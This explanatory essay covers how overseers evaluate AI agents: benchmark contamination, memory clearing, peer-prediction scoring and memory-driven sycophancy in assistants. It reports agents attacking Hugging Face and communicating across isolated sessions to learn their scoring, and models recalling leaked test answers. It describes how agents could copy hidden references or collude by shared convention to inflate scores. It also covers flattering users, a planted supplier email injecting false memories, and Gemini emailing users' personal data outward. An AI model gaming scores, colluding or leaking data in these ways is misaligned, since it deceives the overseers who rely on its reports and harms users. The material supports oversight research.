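Noise and query limits cannot protect a holdout whose answers are already public. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI models can fix bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and must pass tests that it cannot see. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 for a more reliable version, SWE-bench Verified. The tests were hidden only during the evaluation, and the original fixes and the discussions around them remained on the internet, where developers gather training data.

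OpenAI's February 2026 audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, found both leaked answers and faulty tests in the benchmark. To look for leaks, OpenAI had one of its models question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave the details of one fix when told only the task's ID number.

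For the faulty tests, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test would accept only a fix containing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
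- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

These percentages apply to a set of problems chosen because a model often failed them. They amount to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems outside that set. A model without inside knowledge that failed all 82 could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

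Leaked answers raise a benchmark score and faulty tests lower it, so neither effect is visible in the total. But the faulty tests also helped OpenAI detect leaks. Some required an arbitrary function name that the task description didn't give. A model working only from the description is unlikely to guess that name, so passing the test suggests that it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled that a particular release of the software included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention.

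The audit doesn't establish how many points contamination added to any model's score, but OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, and it stopped reporting results on the benchmark. The research institute Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, which had shown fewer and milder signs of contamination. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, a problem that keeping the answers secret can't fix.

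### A benchmark that keeps its problems private

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts an AI agent into simple puzzle games without instructions, so it has to work out the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes three sets of games. Anyone can play the public games. The foundation uses a semi-private set to test companies' models and keeps a fully private set for its competition. In the previous version, public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one, but most of the new games are private. The private games are also harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so that practice on the public set helps less.

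The scores measure efficiency as well as success. If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and an agent needs 100, the agent gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. At launch, no leading model reached 1% overall, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory during a game.

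The foundation has not published the games, so this rise is less likely to come from recalled answers than a rise on SWE-bench Verified would be. Results on the public games are harder to interpret. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes agents that came close to the maximum on all 25. The experimenters hid the benchmark's name and the games' identities, but two of the models came out after the games became public and might have recognized the games from how they looked or behaved. The paper therefore claims only that its agents have exhausted the public set.

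People can also build their knowledge of a test into the system that takes it. The Decoder describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a harness someone had built by hand for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same harness. The harness contained what its builder had learned about the first game, so the model didn't need to remember that game.

Comparing public and private scores can reveal such problems, but only 13 of the 66 papers covered by *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, gave both. The survey found drops of 10–20% from public to private tasks. A drop can have causes other than leaked answers. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 76.1% on the public tasks of the previous version and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Land attributes the gap partly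 to technical trouble with OpenAI's service and to a mode that switched off the model's tools.

A private set can also lose value without any of its items leaking, if the public items resemble them closely enough. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the earlier versions, describes a sign of this in Google's Gemini 3, which used the benchmark's number codes for colors in its reasoning without being told what they were.

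The games are called "semi-private" because the foundation has to send them to a company's servers to test that company's model, and it acknowledges a small chance that they leak. Land's semi-private run used a mode in which OpenAI retains no data.

### Clearing memory between sessions

The coin-toss guesser succeeds only because she keeps every list with its score. An agent that takes the test once per session and starts each session with an empty memory has no earlier scores to combine. A single score would raise its accuracy to about 51%. Clearing memory between sessions therefore stops feedback from accumulating, and the evaluator can still receive exact scores.

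Clearing an agent's memory in the middle of a task can lower its score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves and summarize older material instead of losing it. With them, the model scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An agent can keep its notes until the game ends without carrying them into the next test.

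Clearing memory between sessions works only if agents in separate sessions can't share their scores. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, supposedly isolated agents communicated with each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they mainly sought to understand how they were scored.

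Feedback can also accumulate through the overseer's own choices. Suppose she runs 100 sessions of guessing on the 1,000 coin-toss questions, clears the memory after each, and keeps the instructions that produced the best score. That score will be about 54% on average, even though no session had information from any other. She has to test those instructions on questions she didn't use to choose them.

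Clearing an agent's memory between sessions may not protect the hidden answers if the provider saves the transcripts and trains a later model on them. That model could combine information from a hundred sessions, which the agent could not do with its memory cleared each time. An overseer who relies on clearing memory therefore also needs to know whether the provider keeps the transcripts and what it uses them for.

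She can replace her test problems more easily than the makers of benchmarks, who spend months writing and checking theirs. Each month's work brings new invoices, and she can draw a fresh sample from them if she can establish the correct answers herself. The agent can't work out those answers from the old scores, because the new invoices had not yet arrived when those scores were given.

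## Scoring a model against answers it cannot see

Sometimes an overseer can't establish the correct answer because checking would take too long or the question is too hard for her. Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules for this situation. They reward a report according to how much it helps predict a second report on the same question. The overseer must hide this second report, called the reference, from the agent she is scoring, but she doesn't need to know whether it is right.

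### Why rewarding agreement fails

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the method for settings such as product reviews and grant panels, where there may be no objective outcome to compare a review with. Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other, the obvious scheme, can reward false reports. In the paper's example, half of all products are good and half are bad. A reviewer has a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A reviewer who has just had a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next reviewer will have a good one. If her pay depends on agreement, she does better by claiming a good experience she didn't have.

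Under peer prediction, a central office turns her report into a forecast of the reference reviewer's report, and pays her according to the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the reference reviewer then reported. If she reports a good experience, the office forecasts a 71% chance that the reference will be good. If she reports a bad one, it forecasts 54%. Since she believes 54% herself, honesty gives her the better expected score:

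- honest report: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69
- false report: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75

This holds only if she expects the reference reviewer to be honest too. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing her behavior alone.

Under this scheme, reviewers may read earlier reviews, but the office scores each reviewer only against a report she hasn't seen. Miller and colleagues also suggest choosing the reference reviewer at random after all the reports are in. Reviewers then can't know in advance whose report will be used to score them, just as no one can know which invoices the overseer will draw, and this makes collusion harder to arrange.

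### What a hidden answer is worth

Suppose an agent answers yes/no questions on which both answers are equally likely. The reference is right 80% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with the agent's. A forecaster, usually called the expert, predicts the reference R before and after reading the agent's answer A. The agent's score is the improvement in bits:

log₂ P(R | A) − log₂ P(R).

Without the agent's answer, the expert gives each possible reference 50%. If the agent is always correct, the expert learns to give 80% to a reference that matches. When the reference does match, the agent gains log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. When it doesn't, the agent loses 1.32 bits. On average it earns

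0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ 0.28 bits.

The table gives the average for other agents. In every row but the last, the expert knows how often the agent's answers match the reference.

| Agent's answers | Match with reference | Average score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 80% | 0.28 |
| Correct 90% of the time | 74% | 0.17 |
| Coin tosses | 50% | 0 |
| Copied from the reference on half the questions, otherwise correct | 90% | 0.53 |
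| Always copied from the reference | 100% | 1 |
| Always false, but the expert trusts them | 20% | −0.92 |

The method can rank two agents correctly even when both are more accurate than the reference. But an agent that can open the reference scores up to 1 bit by copying it, over three times its score for answering correctly, even though copying lowers its accuracy from 100% to 80%. Training the agent on these scores would therefore teach it to look for the reference, so peer prediction depends on compartmentalization to keep the reference out of the agent's reach.

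The result in the last row depends on the expert trusting the agent. If the expert learns that an agent always gives the wrong answer, the expert can reverse every report, and the liar scores 0.28 bits, the same as the honest agent. An overseer needs at least a few questions with known answers to tell the two agents apart.

An overseer must also avoid separating the agents too much. In slides on their work with language models, Qiu and colleagues note that an agent has no incentive to report information that only it has, because that information doesn't help predict the other agents' answers. If only one agent opens a photograph showing 80 crates, and the reference rests on an order and an invoice that both list 100, reporting the shortage will lower that agent's score. The researchers' remedy is a group so large and varied that no agent can be sure it is the only one to know something. They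 describe this remedy, and a similar one for collusion, as "more like heuristics than robust solutions". An overseer who uses peer prediction should give both agents the same working documents and keep only their answers apart.

### Experiments with language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) assigned three roles in each round. The source is the model under evaluation, the target supplies the hidden reference answer, and the expert predicts that answer. They tested whether a small, weak model can serve as the expert for much stronger ones.

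1. The expert reads three earlier questions with the answers that the source and the target gave.
2. It then reads a new question and the source's answer, and the software computes the probability that the expert gives to the exact text the target wrote.
3. The software repeats this without any of the source's answers.
4. The source's score is the difference between the two log-probabilities.

The participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is its average across its rounds as source. The score covers the whole written argument, so the expert predicts the target's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions in 85 domains from public tests such as MATH and MMLU, and reworded them to call for free-form answers. They used the correct answers only to check the results.

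The first test compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the expert, the larger versions tended to score higher. Across domains, the average score had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy. The correlation was strong in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), near zero in the humanities (0.02), and negative in general knowledge (−0.56), where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

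In the second test, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to give false but convincing answers. They ran the test with models of 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters and experts of 0.135 to 7 billion. For comparison, they also had the same experts read each answer and mark it from 1 to 10. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the expert's size, these marks were worse than random guesses at identifying the honest models. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times the expert's size, and it worked better as the size gap widened.

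Their explanation is that a strong expert can often predict the target's answer from the question alone, so the source's answer hardly matters. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it a great deal and a false one harms it more, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

The detailed results only partly fit the explanation. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 79% of questions when both were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, but on only 54% when both were the same model as the expert, which does fit. But the honest copy also outscored the deceptive one on 81% of questions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert and participants about a fifth of its size, and on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert and participants more than twice its size. The choice of expert seems to matter as much as the size gap between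 expert and participants. Even at 79%, a single question is weak evidence, but an honest model would come out ahead on most of 21 independent questions more than 99% of the time.

Detecting deliberate lies is also easier than detecting mistakes. In a separate test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores tracked whether each answer was correct.

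| Size of expert or judge, in billions of parameters | Peer prediction: correlation with correctness | Judge: correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to get lower scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label are always low, but that doesn't explain why this one is negative. An overseer with a judge about as capable as the agent would do better to use the judge than this method. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers, so in practice the method needs some ground truth.

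In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as participants, one of them instructed to deceive, and a single 0.135-billion-parameter model as the expert. They first damaged a Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, and worked better than training on a judge's scores, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The experiment therefore supports using peer prediction to repair a model that has learned to deceive, but the same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama model.

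The scores seem to reward more than resemblance to the majority's answers. The trend in the deception test held when Qiu and colleagues repeated it with models from three different families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. It also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to lie. However, all these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest in the deception tests had 27 billion parameters. The participants also answered separately, so the experiments don't show what happens when a model searches for the reference.

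### Agreement by convention

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any participant more. The proof assumes that all the models share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. A second theorem drops this assumption but requires at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ)

participants and as many experts. Here I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, L₀ limits how far their beliefs differ, |𝒜| is the number of possible answers, ε is the most anyone can gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Take a question with four options, none of which anyone ever considers less than 1% likely. Keeping the gain from lying below 0.28 bits, with 95% confidence, could then take about 3,700 participants. A smaller group may well be enough, but the experiments used only a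 handful.

Both theorems apply when one participant changes its behavior and the rest stay honest. When Qiu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Mistral expert and made two or three of the four participants deceptive, the deceptive ones scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even then, a single deceptive participant would generally have raised its score by switching to honesty. The deceptive participants didn't coordinate, so agents that did could do more damage. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

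Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay takes effort, but anyone can see its length at a glance. If all the students grade by length, their grades predict each other perfectly but don't measure quality. Gao and colleagues prove that a scoring rule based only on the students' reports cannot guarantee that honest grading earns the highest score, unless its designer knows in advance how the students' information is distributed. Proofs that honest grading does earn the highest score assume that each student has only one piece of information about each essay.

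Two AI agents could do the same with invoices, for example by reporting a match whenever the digits of the invoice number add up to an even number. Each report would then earn the full bit. The trick fails if the expert detects the rule, because the expert can then predict the reference without the agent's report. A weak expert is less likely to detect it, which is a reason not to use a very small one. Hiding the agents' answers from each other doesn't help, because both can read the invoice number.

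Gao and colleagues favor a simpler scheme. With some probability, a teaching assistant also grades the essay, and the student's reward depends on agreement with that grade. Otherwise the student receives a fixed reward. With enough of these checks, honest grading is each student's best choice whatever the others do. The scheme also needs fewer trusted grades than combining such checks with peer prediction, under a condition met by every applicable peer prediction rule that Gao and colleagues knew of. An overseer who can verify 20 invoices herself should therefore start by checking those. Peer prediction is more useful for questions she can't verify at all, but she has no trusted grades to rely on there.

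### When the reference is wrong

The slides by Qiu and colleagues include a problem from a 1982 SAT, the American college admission test. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? Most people answer three, as the test setters did. The correct answer is four, so an ordinary answer key would mark the best students wrong.

Peer prediction can tolerate a poor reference over many questions, but not on each one. In the yes/no example, the agent that was always correct lost 1.32 bits whenever the reference was wrong, and came out ahead only because the reference was wrong just a fifth of the time. If the agent could tell which questions the reference would get wrong, it could score higher by giving the same wrong answers, even without seeing the reference. Miller and colleagues call this the "Yes-Man" problem, after an employee who has an opinion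 about a business decision and also some idea of what the boss will think of it. They report that no scoring rule can elicit the employee's opinion without also eliciting the guess about the boss's.

Their remedy is to ask the agent for both its own answer and a prediction of what others will say. An agent could answer "four, but most people will say three", which is true and also helps the expert predict the reference. The Bayesian Truth Serum, a related method, asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 40% of people answer four when the group predicted 20%, that answer scores log₂(40/20), or 1 bit. If the other 60% answer three when the group predicted 80%, that answer scores log₂(60/80), or about −0.4 bits.

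Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to train a language model not to change its answers under pressure from users. The model answered each true/false question several times, and each answer came with a prediction of the other answers. The share of answers the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. They also prove that a group that agrees in advance on a common answering rule can't score higher than an honest group. But because one model supplied all the answers, the score measures what that model believes and can't correct mistakes the model makes consistently.

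Different models also share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate.

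Shared errors can reverse a peer prediction ranking. Suppose the reference and a second agent are each right on 80 of 100 questions. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about 4 questions, they agree on 68, and the second agent scores 0.10 bits per question. Each additional shared error adds two agreements. Once they share more than 10 of their 20 errors, they agree on more than 80 questions, and the second agent outscores one that is always right.

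Sharing 10 errors out of 20 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.38. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs of judges in a group of ten AI judges, which made the ten equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, the second agent would earn 0.18 bits, still less than the 0.28 for perfect accuracy. But correlations were stronger among the most capable judges, including judges from different companies, so the margin may be smallest for the models that are hardest for an overseer to check herself.

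She can get a more independent reference from a source other than a model. A warehouse worker who counts the crates in a hurry may be right only 80% of the time, but his miscounts are unrelated to a language model's mistakes in reading an invoice. His count can serve as the reference as long as he doesn't enter it in a file that the agent can open.

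## Assistants that remember their users

Persistent memory is information that an assistant stores in one session and uses in later ones. Over time, it becomes a record of the person the assistant works for. This saves users from repeating themselves, but the assistant can also learn from it what its overseer believes before she asks it to check anything.

### How persistent memory works

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe a typical system, which works in four steps.

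1. Software, usually a language model, goes through past conversations and extracts facts and preferences that may be useful later. If the overseer remarks in March that a certain supplier has never let her down, it may write the note "trusts this supplier".
2. It stores the note in a memory bank, a database separate from the model. The model itself doesn't change.
3. In May, she asks whether a delivery from this supplier was complete. The software searches the memory bank for notes related to her question.
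4. It inserts those notes into the prompt next to the question, and the model answers from both.

When an assistant has memory, its answer in a new conversation depends on the user's question and on the saved notes that a search using that question returns. The user may have forgotten that those notes exist.

Many commercial assistants load all their notes about a user instead of searching for the relevant ones. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that companies increasingly do this at the start of every conversation. When an overseer asks about a delivery, the assistant then also receives a note about her health.

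### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), along with temporary chats, which neither use memory nor add to it. Deleting an ordinary chat did not delete the notes ChatGPT had saved from it. According to company announcements cited by Pulipaka and colleagues, Gemini gained memory for paying subscribers in November 2024, and Claude gained it for teams at work in September 2025.

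In April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past chats. Willison (2025) quotes the announcement in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* and notes that only paying users had the feature at first. Free users got a lighter version that June.

The saved notes tended to go out of date. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's example of a user whose notes included both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that updates memories automatically and writes a summary that the user can read and correct. It builds on a background process called "dreaming", which selects memories from old chats. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives OpenAI's own figures for the improvement in recall. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* now also lists files and the content of connected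 apps such as Gmail as sources, in addition to chats.

Most users have memory because it was on by default and they never turned it off. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) lists seven assistants with long-term memory, and only Mistral's has it off by default. The paper also cites a study in which users had asked for only 4% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory. But Meta AI and Perplexity dropped long-term memory during 2026, while Jarin and colleagues were preparing their audit.

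### When agreement stops being evidence

Suppose the overseer is 70% sure that a delivery was complete. She asks an assistant that reads the paperwork and gets such questions right 80% of the time. If it doesn't know what she thinks and it agrees with her, she can raise her confidence to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90.

Now suppose the assistant has a note of her opinion. Half the time it repeats that opinion, and the other half it answers from the paperwork. It then agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, so when it agrees, she can be only 78% confident that she is right.

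| How often the assistant repeats her opinion | Confidence that its agreement justifies | Chance that it corrects her when she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 80% |
| Half the time | 78% | 40% |
| Always | 70% | 0% |

If she doesn't know that the assistant repeats her opinion, she will be 90% confident in every case. An answer that contradicts her is as informative as before, because the assistant contradicts her only when it has used the paperwork. But she gets fewer of these answers, so she misses more of her own mistakes.

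Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favor agreement with the user over accuracy. In most earlier tests, the user stated an opinion in the same conversation. A careful overseer could avoid the problem by withholding her opinion and asking neutrally whether the delivery was complete. A neutral question doesn't hide her opinion from an assistant that can look it up in memory, whereas the employee in the Yes-Man problem had to guess what the boss thought. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a user asks only whether the Great Wall is visible from space, and the assistant retrieves a note saying her school taught her that it is.

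### PersistBench

Pulipaka and colleagues presented PersistBench at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. Each of its 500 samples has a question and 4 to 16 notes about an invented user, and they ran it on 18 models. Two hundred samples test for leakage between domains, where a note about one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another. Another 200 test for memory-induced sycophancy, where the answer should be objective but shifts towards a belief or self-image in the notes. The last 100 test whether a model uses notes that are helpful.

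| Model | Leakage: failure rate | Sycophancy: failure rate | Useful memory: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for samples that make models fail, so these rates don't show how often assistants fail in everyday use. One model wrote notes and questions, three others answered, and a judge model scored the answers. The search then produced variations on whatever had caused the worst failures. The researchers tested the top candidates on more models, kept those that still caused failures, and had people remove the unnatural ones. Of 660 sycophancy candidates, 206 remained. A collection chosen for causing failures can't be used to estimate the risk in deployed products, though Pulipaka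 and colleagues believe the sycophancy samples approximate it.

The scoring raises the rates further, because a model fails a leakage or sycophancy sample if any one of three attempts fails. If only one attempt is counted, the median rates drop to 28% for leakage and 87% for sycophancy. The judge also makes mistakes. In a sample of leakage answers, a human annotator accepted about a third of those the judge had marked as failures.

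The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute rates. Claude Opus 4.5 almost always used helpful notes and seldom let irrelevant ones affect its answers, so a model can do both. But it failed most of the sycophancy samples. A user's belief about the subject of a question is harder to ignore than an unrelated fact, because the belief looks relevant.

In one group of samples, the notes describe the user as an expert, and the models deferred to her supposed expertise 92% of the time. This closely resembles the overseer's position, since an overseer is often an expert. An assistant that remembers her expertise may be less likely to tell her that she has misread an invoice.

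All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. Pulipaka and colleagues tested them only in conversation, not as agents that use tools or carry out plans in several steps. An agent that can open the delivery note might correct a false belief that a chatbot would repeat, or it might not open the note because its memory already suggests an answer.

### How much of the agreement comes from memory

Models can be sycophantic without any memory, so the failure rates should be compared with a baseline. When Pulipaka and colleagues removed the notes, five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy samples on average. This figure may be too high, because the judge could still see the notes and may have counted coincidental agreement as a failure. In another test, on 50 samples, they replaced each user's notes with notes from other samples. Failure rates, which had ranged from 59% to 100% across models,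 fell to between 6% and 42%. Most of the failures therefore came from the content of the notes.

Xiang and colleagues tested models on factual questions without memory and with each of seven memory systems. Each test included a conversation in which the user had said something that pointed to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of questions correctly without memory and 56% to 63% with it, depending on the system. The share of answers that followed the user's misleading remark rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%. These tests also focus on cases where memory is likely to cause errors, since every one contains a misleading memory.

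In the same experiment, 33% of the model's answers still followed the user when it could read the entire earlier conversation instead of notes. So most of the damage came from having the user's remarks at all, and some memory systems added to it. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the problem to extraction. It reports sycophancy rates up to 40% higher with memory systems than when models had the conversation itself, and finds that the software tends to keep a user's misconception while dropping the correction that followed. If the assistant had replied in March that the trusted supplier shipped short three times in ten, the note might record the user's trust in the supplier without that reply.

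Giving the assistant better evidence doesn't reliably cancel a misleading note. Xiang and colleagues tested cases where a user's preference conflicted with the facts, such as a favorite laptop with worse specifications than a rival. With a memory system called Mem0, the small model Qwen3-8B was right in 70% of the roughly ten cases where the software retrieved only the facts, but in 36% of the cases where it retrieved both the facts and the preference.

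Asking the assistant whether it is sure does not help either. When Xiang and colleagues added that question, DeepSeek's average performance fell by 10 to 28 percentage points, depending on the memory setup. An overseer who double-checks this way may therefore push the assistant further towards her own view.

### Memories from real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 students at American colleges for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. The students used a chatbot for their own purposes for two weeks and asked it an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal disputes, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

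Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile that software distilled from that history. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
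| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had far more effect than the conversations it was drawn from, although it contained less information. Jain and colleagues suspect that the cause was the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile. If so, part of the problem is that the developer tells the model to please a particular person, and withholding facts about her would not fix that part. GPT-5.1's results show that the effect is not inevitable.

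A second test gives more support for withholding information. The students rated how closely the model's explanations of policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes matched their own politics. Chat history moved the explanations towards a student's views only where the model could infer those views. The shift was modest, at a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

### Filters and project-only memory

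One way to limit the damage is to insert fewer notes. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that passed only notes whose wording was mathematically similar to the question. Its strictest setting cut leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But it also nearly switched memory off, and the models failed 97% of the samples where memory would have helped.

They also had a second model choose which notes to insert. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, while sycophancy hardly changed. This makes sense if the second model chooses notes by relevance. A note that the overseer trusts a supplier is relevant to a question about that supplier, so it passes the filter even though she would want to keep it out.

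Instructing models on how to use what they remember about users has mixed results. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models several rules, including never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. The rules helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left three other models highly sycophantic. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek to use memory only where appropriate, it improved by up to 32 points at handling conflicts between memory and evidence. It also became 13 to 21 points worse at using preferences it should have followed.

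Project-only memory is a form of compartmentalization that limits what an assistant remembers to the conversations within one project. If the barrier holds, a remark in the overseer's travel project can't affect how the assistant handles her invoices, and nobody has to judge which notes are relevant. A belief she expressed in the invoice project itself can still influence the assistant. To get an independent opinion on an invoice, she could put the documents into a separate project where she has never discussed the supplier, so that the assistant has the evidence but not her opinion.

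### What users can see and delete

An overseer can take into account the information an assistant has about her only if she can find out what it is. Jarin and colleagues audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two users, gave them values for 83 personal attributes such as postcode, income and medical history, and mentioned these in ordinary conversations without asking the assistants to remember anything.

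They then deleted the chats and kept the stored memories. To find out what remained, they read each product's memory page, asked the assistant in general terms what it remembered, and asked about every attribute by name. Finally, they deleted the memories too, waited 48 hours, and asked again.

| Assistant | Attributes found, out of 83 | Attributes on the memory page | Direct questions that revealed the attribute, before deleting memories | After deleting memories |
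|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 10% | 1% |

ChatGPT's memory page showed about half of what the auditors could find. Gemini and Copilot showed nothing, although both had kept dozens of attributes. Asking "What do you remember about me?" revealed little more than reading the page. On average, questions about specific attributes revealed about 20 percentage points more than either method.

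Deletion worked well for Claude and Gemini, helped somewhat with ChatGPT, and made little difference to Copilot. But in a second set of accounts, where the users had pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", deletion cut Copilot's rate from 33% to 2%. All five assistants still revealed something in that set.

Jarin and colleagues chose rare values so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess, but guessing is harder to rule out for something like relationship status, which has only a few possible values. The sample was also small, with two invented users on free accounts. A longer wait might have produced lower figures, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, according to its help page. For Gemini, the auditors could not find the option described in Google's instructions for deleting all memories, so they deleted the account's activity instead.

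The pasted text also raised the number of attributes that Copilot stored from 33 to 54, and the number that Claude stored from 26 to 39. The assistants had treated words in a document as a request from the user. In the same way, a supplier's email that includes "please remember that we always ship in full" could lead an assistant to store a claim that the overseer never made and doesn't believe. If the memory page omits it, she has no reason to suspect that later answers about this supplier are based on the supplier's own claim.

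Assistants can also send memories outside the product. Gemini was the only one of the five that would send emails on its own in these tests. When the auditors gave it prompts designed to draw out personal information, its emails to an outside recipient revealed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once. None of those 59 appeared in the conversation that led to the email.

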